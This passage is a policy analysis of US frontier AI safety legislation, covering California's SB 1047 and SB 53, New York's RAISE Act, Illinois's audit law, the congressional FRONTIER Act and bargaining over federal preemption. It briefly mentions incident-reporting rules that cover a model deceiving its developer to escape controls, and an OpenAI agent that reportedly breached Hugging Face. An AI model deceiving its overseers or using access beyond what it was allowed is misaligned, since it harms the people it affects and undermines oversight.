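SB 53's bigger majority might have helped in a different way, by making a veto override possible. An override in California takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 53 passed with enough votes in both, while SB 1047 was six short in the Assembly. But California legislators have not overridden a governor in decades, and members who support a bill may still be unwilling to fight their own party's governor over it. Newsom is unlikely to have signed SB 53 because he feared an override.

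He sounds fairly sympathetic to regulation in his veto message, which a Senate committee quoted at length in its analysis of SB 53. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". But he objected that SB 1047 was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

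Newsom also objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 too applies only to developers of very large models, but he signed it. If he meant what he wrote in 2024, something other than the bill's coverage must have persuaded him.

The expert report is one possible explanation. After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to design a framework for regulating these systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The timing fits well, since the group published its final report in June 2025 and Wiener added the main duties on developers in July. The report gave Newsom the evidence he had asked for, and a bill based on it was harder for him to reject. But it doesn't explain why the audits disappeared,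 since the group viewed outside verification favourably.

SB 1047 and SB 53 also differed in company support. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said after the August 2024 amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright. An endorsement from a company the law would regulate was useful to Newsom, who worried about driving the industry away. In the announcement *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), his office stressed that the law would build public trust while still spurring innovation.

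However, company support and the size of the bill overlap as explanations, because companies had less to object to once the shutdown rule, the ban on risky releases and the audits were gone. If Anthropic's endorsement persuaded Newsom, narrowing the bill may have helped by winning that endorsement.

Newsom wrote in 2024 that a California-only approach might be justified "especially absent federal action by Congress", and cited the work of the US AI Safety Institute and risk analyses by his own agencies. By the time SB 53 reached him, President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI and Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law. Wiener's office used this to argue for the bill.

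One governor's decisions on two bills are too little evidence to tell these explanations apart. The most likely explanation is that removing the harshest duties was necessary, and that the report and the federal retreat made signing easier. It is much less clear that Wiener had to remove everything he did. The full Assembly never voted on a version of SB 53 with audits, and two Assembly committees approved the bill in July 2025 with no votes against. Illinois's later experience suggests that audits, at least, do not necessarily cause a bill to fail.

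### New York amends its law after signing it

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) passed both chambers in June 2025, before SB 53 was law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislative leaders agreed to change it. The June version would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. The negotiated version follows SB 53 much more closely, and cuts the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

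New Yorkers call such changes chapter amendments. The governor signs the original bill, and the legislature passes the agreed changes in its next session. This is a trade of promises across two separate votes, the kind of deal that failed among blocs A, B and C. Once Hochul had signed, the legislature could have kept the stronger law. It passed the changes anyway, presumably because its leaders have to deal with her again over every budget and later bill.

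The trade also came later than the ones in vote-trading theory, after the RAISE Act already had its majorities. Its sponsors gave up some of its content to win over the governor. In California, Wiener made similar concessions only after an earlier bill failed, which set him back a year.

The final law differs from SB 53 in some ways. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, compared with 15 days in California. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file up-to-date information about their ownership and business, which California does not. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

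### Illinois adds the audits

Illinois went furthest with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins (2026) calls this a significant new obligation with no equivalent in California or New York. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies covered.

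Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Illinois bill passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously. anintent (2026), a website citing NBC News, gives the counts as 110–0 and 52–5. Democrats hold 78 House seats and 40 Senate seats, so if those counts are right, at least 32 Republican representatives and 12 Republican senators voted for mandatory audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026.

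But the Illinois audit is milder than the one in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. SB 1047's auditor would have checked compliance with a law that banned some releases outright. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the Illinois auditor confirms that a company has met its own published standards. The requirement therefore has the same weakness as the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit. Companies also have until 2028 to prepare.

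Illinois legislators had an easier choice than Californians in other ways. Theirs was the third such law, and California already required large developers to publish a framework, so an audit adds a check on an existing document. Most of the big developers also have their headquarters in California, where legislators hear more about lost jobs and investment. The unanimous Illinois vote is good evidence that audits don't automatically divide the parties, but weaker evidence that California would have passed the same clause in 2024.

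Some states have separately considered who may act as an auditor. Virginia legislators considered licensing independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess AI developers. The law they enacted in 2026, SB 384, only requires a state commission to study the idea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors, and its SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers that volunteered. Neither bill, in that form, would have required developers to hire an auditor.

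### The frontier laws side by side

| Bill | Incident reporting | Evaluation requirement | Compute disclosure | Final votes | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | yes | yes, with yearly outside audits | no, but cluster operators would have had to check on customers | Assembly 48–16 (for: 46 Democrats, 2 Republicans; against: 7 Democrats, 9 Republicans); Senate 30–9 | never; vetoed 29 September 2024 |
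| California SB 53 | yes, within 15 days | indirect: developers publish how they assess risks | no | Assembly 59–7 (for: 55 Democrats, 4 Republicans); Senate 29–8 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | yes, within 72 hours | indirect, as in California | no | passed both chambers in June 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | yes, within 72 hours | indirect, plus yearly outside audits of compliance | no | House 110–0 (at least 32 Republicans for); Senate 52–5 (at least 12 Republicans for) | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

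The "yes" for incident reporting means that legislators in the three states have agreed on a fairly weak form of the measure. According to Future of Privacy Forum, the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or a loss of property, although they also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. In California, a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, while the FRONTIER Act would require a report on the theft itself. A law that required companies to report near misses might face more opposition.

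None of these laws came from a shifting coalition. Democrats control both chambers and the governorship in all three states, and they supplied nearly all of the votes in California. Republicans added to the majority in Illinois, but Democrats could have passed the bill without them. A sponsor in such a state mostly needs to satisfy one party and one governor. Relying on one party would fail in Congress because of the Senate's sixty-vote rule and the president's veto.

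The laws do reach well beyond the states that passed them. Illinois legislators estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reports, and Crowell & Moring describe the result as a de facto national framework. Each legislature acted separately, yet a developer that wants to operate in all three states has to comply with the combination. It will face the shorter reporting deadline from New York and Illinois and the audit from Illinois, without any legislature having had to pass the strictest version of everything. (A federal law that displaced state rules on model development could undo this.)

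### Connecticut passes a broad law

Connecticut offers some evidence against the view that narrow bills do better. State Senator James Maroney's SB 2 dealt mainly with AI systems that make important decisions about people, for instance in hiring or lending, and was similar in subject to Colorado's AI Act. The Senate passed versions of it in 2024 and 2025. Maroney cut the bill back considerably in 2025, but Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, opposed it both years, and the House never voted on it.

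In 2026 Connecticut's legislature passed SB 5, a broad AI law, and Governor Ned Lamont signed it. One provision requires employers that announce mass layoffs to tell the state's Labor Department whether the cuts are related to their use of AI.

If SB 5 passed through a trade, the trade does not seem to have satisfied the tech industry. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an industry group, opposed the bill at a hearing in March. In May the group asked Lamont to veto it and warned of "a fragmented regulatory environment". In California and New York, by contrast, the sponsors dropped duties from their bills that the industry particularly disliked.

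The trade may have been among legislators instead. A layoff notice costs employers little and could appeal to members who care more about jobs than about AI. That would fit the theory of vote trading, in which each group of members gets the title it wants. But we can't tell from a law's contents which parts its supporters insisted on. SB 5 could equally be a bundle of provisions that would each have passed alone, and Lamont's change of position may have mattered more than the number of titles.

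SB 5 also doesn't show that legislators will pass the three measures discussed here as part of a broad package. Lamont had already signed it when DLA Piper and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) described Illinois as the third state with a law on frontier developers, after California and New York. Neither firm counted Connecticut, so SB 5 apparently lacks comparable duties. It is a counterexample to the claim that broad AI bills fail, but it is little evidence of whether legislators will accept incident reporting or audits.

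### Which measures have won their own majority

Incident reporting has the best record, with laws in three states. Each law also included published safety frameworks and other duties, and no roll call in the table was on reporting alone. In the final vote on SB 53, 29 senators accepted reporting along with the rest of the bill. Some of the eight who voted no might have supported reporting by itself but objected to the frameworks or the penalties.

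Only Illinois has passed a requirement for outside audits, and it did so as part of a larger bill. California dropped audits twice, once through a veto and once through an amendment made before any floor vote. It is therefore unclear whether audits lacked a majority in California or the sponsor gave them up because he expected the governor to object. All three states have passed the weaker requirement to publish risk assessments, but always together with incident reporting.

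None of the three states has passed compute disclosure. Like the FRONTIER Act, their laws use training compute only to decide who is covered. The filings in New York and Illinois are about ownership and business information. California's cluster rule failed with SB 1047, and Wiener left it out when he brought back other parts of that bill in 2025.

Compute disclosure may be missing less because of fierce opposition than because it lacks keen supporters. The sponsors in these states assembled large majorities without it. No one has much reason to add it to the package unless some group of legislators refuses to support the package without it, as bloc C did.

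## What happened when Congress split its AI package into separate bills?

Unlike the three state legislatures, Congress can rarely pass such a law with one party's votes, so Obernolte and Trahan wrote their AI legislation together. They first released a very large package, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Sponsors circulate such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill, so a draft has no bill number and no committee can approve it.

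The draft ran to 269 pages in four titles, which Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists as frontier AI governance, workforce, cybersecurity, and research, development and international cooperation. The draft put safety duties on companies that had trained a frontier model and earned at least $500 million a year. It also overrode state laws on AI development for three years. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the sponsors argued that both parties had to write the framework for it to "survive changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities".

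The draft quickly met opposition. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO objected to its preemption clause, although two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also describes opposition from industry groups. According to Hendrix, Ted Lieu and the other co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The White House was another obstacle because it had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports.

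The full draft also faced as many as eight committees, so its sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, divided it by jurisdiction, giving each piece its own committee as far as possible. Câmara and Eguia's proposer instead divides a package so that each piece has its own majority.

### Were there eleven bills or more?

Saxena gives two conflicting accounts of the split. In one, eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July. In the other, the sponsors split the whole draft into eleven bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. The FRONTIER Act came from the same draft but went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, so it can't be one of the eleven bills that the Science Committee approved.

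Committee records show that the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills at one meeting, held on 25 June according to Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026). At a later meeting, the committee added one more AI bill, the USA Act, along with bills on earthquakes, geothermal energy and engineering biology. These eleven AI bills seem to be only the Science Committee's share. Counting the FRONTIER Act, the split produced at least twelve bills, and possibly more if other committees received parts of the workforce and cybersecurity titles.

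| Bill | What it would do | Committee vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) | give researchers access to shared computing power and data | 29–0 |
| NSF AI Education Act (H.R. 5351) | fund AI scholarships and training | 33–0 |
| LIFT AI Act (H.R. 5584) | fund AI literacy in schools | 34–1 |
| READ AI Models Act (H.R. 6461) | develop voluntary templates for documenting AI models | 35–0 |
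| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act (H.R. 8893) | support standards for detecting and labelling AI-made content | 35–0 |
| USA Act (H.R. 9326) | strengthen the US role in international technical standards | voice vote |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) | set up voluntary reporting of AI flaws | 29–0 |
| Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9334) | train people to evaluate and govern AI | 35–0 |
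| AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act (H.R. 9341) | write voluntary guidelines for preparing federal data | 29–0 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | put the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law | 29–0 |
| Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act (H.R. 9372) | improve measurement of data centres' energy and water use | 34–1 |

"Split" is a slightly misleading word, because much of the June draft was probably a bundle of existing proposals, which the split turned back into separate bills. The House numbers bills in the order members introduce them, and H.R. 8516 dates from late April 2026, so the first four bills in the table, which have lower numbers, are older than the draft. Some of the ideas are older still. Axios (2024) reported that the same committee approved nine AI bills in September 2024, including a CREATE AI Act, a LIFT AI Act, an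 NSF AI Education Act and a Workforce for AI Trust Act. All four were back before the committee in 2026.

None of the eleven bills would impose any of the three safety duties. The flaw-reporting bill comes closest. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, build a national database of AI failures and vulnerabilities, but companies could choose whether to report. The CREATE AI Act would hand out computing power, but it wouldn't make developers disclose how much they use. The committee did add some safety work by amendment, such as requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study how far AI systems are doing AI research by themselves.

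The committee got its near-unanimous votes partly by keeping disputed material out of the bills, so the votes are weaker evidence for separate bills than they seem. Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, withdrew an amendment on child safety assessments. Two other Democratic amendments to the education bill, including one to create AI centres at community colleges, failed on recorded votes. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's top Democrat, complained in a statement from her office that Republicans had defeated several Democratic priorities and barred others from consideration. She still backed the bills and hoped the House would take them up before the end of the Congress.

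Bills with this much support are well suited to suspension of the rules, because they should easily get the two-thirds vote it requires. Yet none had reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The day before, Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. The House then left until after the November election, and by early December there was no sign of a floor vote on any of the bills. The sponsors had solved the committee problem for the easy bills, but the majority's leaders weren't giving them floor time.

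### Did the split win over the draft's opponents?

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with the same four colleagues who had supported the draft. The six sponsors were evenly divided between the parties. Several outside groups changed their position, however:

- Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the draft because it thought the preemption clause reached too far. It endorsed the FRONTIER Act as "the best proposal (so far)".
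- The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing, also backed the new bill. Its US policy director had had concerns about the draft.
- Encode AI, an advocacy group, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft, but said that important issues remained.

These statements come from *ICYMI* and *What They're Saying*, two press releases from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's co-author, so they are a selection of friendly reactions. Neither of the two trade associations that had backed the draft is among the supporters quoted, but that doesn't mean they opposed the new bill.

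The groups that explained why they had changed their minds mostly cited changes in content. The sponsors had spent seven weeks revising the frontier provisions. They narrowed preemption to the catastrophic risks the bill regulates and tightened the rules on audits and reporting. Public Knowledge had objected to one clause, which the sponsors rewrote. The group might well have accepted the full 269 pages with the same change.

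Two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had breached Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, cited the breach in explaining her support for the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who thought the bill "actually worth going for", said that outside evaluation looked especially useful after the events of the previous weeks.

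The scope, the content and the news all changed in the same seven weeks, so nobody can measure the effect of the split by itself. The split may have helped indirectly, because sponsors of a bill that regulates only catastrophic risk will find it hard to justify overriding state laws on anything else. That made the narrower clause an obvious choice for the smaller bill, but the sponsors could also have written it into the large draft.

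Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI rules, welcomed some of the changes but wanted more. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, its president, Brad Carson, objected that preemption would start at once, while the market for outside auditors would take years to develop. He also disliked letting developers make the initial decision about whether to release a dangerous model. He pointed out that preemption would now be permanent, whereas in the draft it would have expired after three years. AVERI shared his worry about the timing, but it supported the bill and wanted the problem fixed.

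ARI's remaining complaint, that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, may result from the split. The June draft covered whistleblower protections, but the FRONTIER Act grew out of the draft's Commerce-focused parts, and another committee generally handles employment protections. Obernolte's separate 2025 bill to protect AI whistleblowers went to the Education and Workforce Committee, which still hadn't voted on it in late November 2026, as Broadband Breakfast reports. Dividing a bill by jurisdiction can therefore remove a provision that some supporters consider essential, even if nobody in the negotiations opposes it.

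Even after the split, the FRONTIER Act went to both the Science Committee and Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan. Despite its endorsements, the bill had only 11 cosponsors in mid-November by Crowell & Moring's count, up from five at introduction. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced, but thought that passing such a law would be "a pretty heavy lift".

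Splitting the package produced a set of easy bills with almost no opponents and one hard bill with nearly all of the conflict. The same members supported all of the science bills, and the hard bill didn't gain a new majority when its sponsors separated it from them. This differs from a shifting coalition, as in the example of three parties that each lose one vote and win two, where each bill has different opponents.

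The split also gave up a little bargaining power. A member who wants the shared research computers in the CREATE AI Act can now vote for them without accepting outside audits. Obernolte plans to recombine the bills for a December floor vote, which would restore that bargaining power if the science bills haven't passed by then. But the science bills are probably a weak incentive. Members already support them unanimously and may see no reason to vote for something they dislike to get them, and Lofgren might not want to risk ten popular bills to help a disputed one.

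### The sponsors drift apart

Recombining the pieces in December also required the FRONTIER Act to advance in committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Instead, the election on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, and the sponsors' interests began to diverge.

Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had agreed to the earlier version but had not signed on to the changes. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The revision is closer to the position of Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, who complained to the Washington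 Examiner in June that the earlier draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

Trahan's change of course is understandable. She needed a Republican partner to get a hearing at all while Republicans controlled the House, but from January a bill can pass the House with Democratic votes alone. That makes the approval of Democrats like Lieu more valuable to her than Obernolte's. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, and he is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. But Obernolte could still help win Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, and a bill would need both even with a Democratic House.

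Other members have formed their own partnerships. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November. (Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, uses the same name for a different proposal, under which NIST would lead AI model testing.) In March, Jacobs and Beyer had worked with another Republican, Mike Lawler of New York, on a bill that would require transparency about how developers build, train and deploy their models, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026). Lawler then joined another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, on a bill about government testing.

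| Proposal | Main subject | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | incident reporting, audits and preemption | Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | disclosure about models | Jacobs, Beyer | Lawler |
| AI Kill Switch Act | shutdown powers | Lieu | Moran |
| American AI Security Act | government testing before release | Gottheimer | Lawler |
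| SAFE AI Act outline | AI safety | Jacobs, Beyer | Maloy |

The Gottheimer–Lawler bill, introduced on 10 November, is a fairly clean example of a standalone evaluation requirement. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

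The table looks more like the start of a shifting coalition than the Science Committee's votes do, because the partners change from bill to bill. But the table lists only sponsors. A member can sponsor a bill that has no prospect of a vote, and sponsoring one bill doesn't mean she would oppose the others.

Many of these people now belong to the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer launched on 19 November. Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026) lists the three co-chairs and 26 other founding members, including Trahan, Obernolte, Jacobs, Maloy, Lieu, Gottheimer and Lofgren. Eight of the 29 are Republicans. The caucus plans to develop its own proposals, endorse existing bipartisan bills and give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute. It could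 get the rival sponsors to agree on a common text, but it is a voluntary group and cannot send a bill to the floor.

### Who could put a package together?

If the House gave a select committee on AI the power to write legislation, the committee might be able to negotiate incident reporting, evaluations and compute disclosure together, instead of waiting for several committees to finish separate pieces. Many select committees can only investigate and make recommendations, which would help much less. Hakeem Jeffries, whom Democrats have nominated for Speaker, declined in October to rule out creating one for AI. In November, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

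The Senate has a similar dispute. Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, challenged Chuck Schumer for the Democratic leadership and lost on 1 December. Schumer hasn't said whether he supports such a committee. The House's decision should become clear in January, when the new Congress meets and adopts its rules. Those rules usually settle questions about select committees, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026).

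The existing committees understandably object to a select committee, because a chair who gives up AI loses influence over a subject on which voters, donors and companies all want something. But without a select committee, someone else has to coordinate, and the bipartisan AI task force is gone. Johnson refused to reconvene it in 2025, so Democrats set up their own commission, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*.

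That commission may be better placed to advance a bill than it looks. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* lists its members as Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer, Lofgren and Frank Pallone. Pallone is the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, and FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* reports that Lofgren is in line to chair the Science Committee. Those are the two committees that received the FRONTIER Act. If their leaders agreed on a text with Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, the Speaker would have little procedural reason to hold it up.

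Two things weaken the commission's ability to assemble packages. It contains no Republicans, and some groups that want safety laws distrust it because AI companies and investors have supported its members' campaigns. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that ARI, Encode and others asked Democratic leaders to keep allies of big technology companies from chairing the key committees. The groups also want chairs who refuse to override stronger state laws, which would rule out some of the deals a chair might offer Republicans.

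### The vote count for January 2027

Republicans will hold at least 173 House seats, and three seats were still unassigned at the start of December. The Democrats' 56 Senate seats include two independents who vote with them. The count below assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
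| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | none; 41 Democrats can defect |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The number of House Republicans needed for an override could fall to 28 if Democrats win all three unassigned seats. An override takes two-thirds of those voting, so for every three Republicans who stay away instead of voting no, Democrats need two fewer Republican votes. If six Republican senators were absent, an override would take 63 of 94 votes, and seven Republican votes would be enough. Absences don't help to end debate on a bill, because that takes 60 votes however many senators turn up.

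Assuming that Democrats will vote together is optimistic. Bernie Sanders in the Senate and Greg Casar in the House want to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Members who share their view might see audits and incident reports as far too weak. Gottheimer and others are closer to the industry. The House majority can lose up to 41 members and still win a simple-majority vote, but each Democratic senator who defects raises the number of Republicans needed by one.

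Supporters seem able to win the votes of four Republican senators, though perhaps not for every bill. Josh Hawley already sponsors a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would require testing before release. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that John Thune, the Republican leader, and Ted Cruz drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune could probably persuade others to join these three. But a coalition built around Hawley would start from government testing, while one built around Thune and Cruz would start from their own draft, so a text that suits one group could lose the other.

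The Senate has assembled a large majority on a related subject. On 9 November it voted 73–25 to advance a bill that combines faster federal permitting with protection for electricity customers against the costs of data centres. Democrats held 47 seats at the time, so at least 26 Republicans voted yes. However, the vote only advanced the bill, and one of the sponsors, Shelley Moore Capito, was a Republican. The bill also looks like a package in the bargaining sense, since it offers something both to members who want more construction and to those who worry about electricity prices. The vote is therefore weak evidence about whether those Republicans would support duties on AI developers against the president's wishes.

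An override would be much harder. It would need votes from a quarter of the 44 Republican senators and nearly a fifth of House Republicans. The caucus has eight House Republicans. Adding Franklin and Houchin from the FRONTIER Act and Lawler from the testing bill makes eleven, so even if all of them kept their seats and agreed on one text, a sponsor would still have to find another 20 House Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers even the caucus's Republican membership notable, given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Joining a caucus is a much smaller step than voting to override a president of one's own party.

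A bill that Trump is willing to sign needs only the four senators. His June executive order set up voluntary reviews of new models and explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing, so he is unlikely to sign a bill requiring audits or testing unless it also includes something he wants. The most obvious offer is the national standard that the White House requested. However, Trahan's revision would leave stricter state laws in force, and Lieu would reject a bill that overrode them.

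## Would companies accept safety rules in exchange for preemption?

Trading preemption for safety duties would give developers one federal rule in place of many state laws, and would give safety advocates duties that bind frontier developers nationwide. Such a package is more likely to pass if the big developers accept the duties, because the members of Congress who want preemption listen to those developers.

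Some companies would apparently accept this trade. Anthropic has shown members of Congress its own draft bill, which combines safety rules with preemption. Trade associations are warier of audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a tech industry group, who generally supported the bipartisan June draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime".

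### Why neither side wants to go first

Suppose developers gain 3 from preemption and lose 2 from federal duties, while safety advocates gain 3 from the duties and lose 2 from the end of the state laws. The full trade gives each side a net gain of 1.

If Congress passes preemption alone, developers are at +3. Accepting the duties would take them down to +1, so they have a strong reason to fight the second bill, and the advocates stay at −2. If the duties pass first, developers have federal duties on top of the state laws, and the advocates have no reason to give up the state laws by supporting preemption. Blocs A, B and C had the same problem with promises across separate votes, and a single final vote is again the obvious remedy.

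The problem is worse in Congress because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. Once one side has its half of the deal, it needs only 41 senators, or a president willing to veto, to block the other half.

The numbers are the same for both fears, but the advocates probably have more to lose. If preemption passed alone, states could not enforce their frontier laws and nothing would replace them. If duties passed alone, developers would mostly face duplicate paperwork, because the federal proposals have much the same requirements as the state laws.

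### Preemption with nothing in return

Supporters of preemption first tried to get it without accepting any safety duties. In 2025 Ted Cruz led an effort to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, and the House passed a version in a large budget bill. The Senate took up that bill under reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority, so Republicans could have passed the moratorium without Democratic votes. But on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove it.

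That vote total exaggerates the opposition. Blackburn had briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions. Once she withdrew her support, the moratorium was clearly going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Still, Republicans controlled the Senate and needed no Democratic votes, but they could not unite behind preemption that imposed no duties on companies.

Blackburn seems to have objected more to the terms of preemption than to preemption itself. The draft she released the following March combines preemption with protections for children, creators and conservative speech (Lennett 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). According to Mondaq, the draft would override state laws only where they conflict with it.

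Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a second attempt, in the defence bill of December 2025, also failed. Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order required the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from a federal broadband programme.

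An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself. Federal law overrides conflicting state law under the Constitution, but that takes a statute or a regulation authorised by one. Lau and colleagues report that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made this point at the time.

The administration has gained some leverage anyway. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the new law drops "many important safety and testing requirements". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC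 replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

Utah had a similar experience with HB 286, a frontier AI bill from the Republican Doug Fiefia. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to a Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Neither case proves that federal pressure decided the outcome, and Colorado's politicians had been unhappy with their law from the start. Utah's Republican voters didn't hold the bill against Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

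On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework. Lennett's list of what it offered in return includes protections for children and against higher energy costs, but no safety duties for frontier developers. The White House also opposed creating a new federal body to write rules for AI broadly. That opposition could hinder the FRONTIER Act, which gives a new Under Secretary the power to write rules, although only on catastrophic risk.

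### Four versions of the trade

Since June 2026, four texts have offered preemption and safety duties together.

| Text | What developers gain | What states lose | What each side holds if talks fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June draft | three years without state laws on how they build models | power over model development, including existing laws | developers avoid federal audits; in June, states held the California and New York laws, with Illinois's awaiting signature |
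| FRONTIER Act, Section 9(b) | a permanent ban on state duties in three areas | the core of their frontier laws | developers avoid licensed verifiers and federal shutdown orders; states keep all three laws |
| Trahan's November outline | relief from weaker state rules | weaker rules only | developers avoid new federal duties but still face every state law; states lose the chance of a national minimum |
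| Anthropic's draft | one rule in the same three areas, and a court hearing before any shutdown | some laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | developers stay under state law; states keep their laws |

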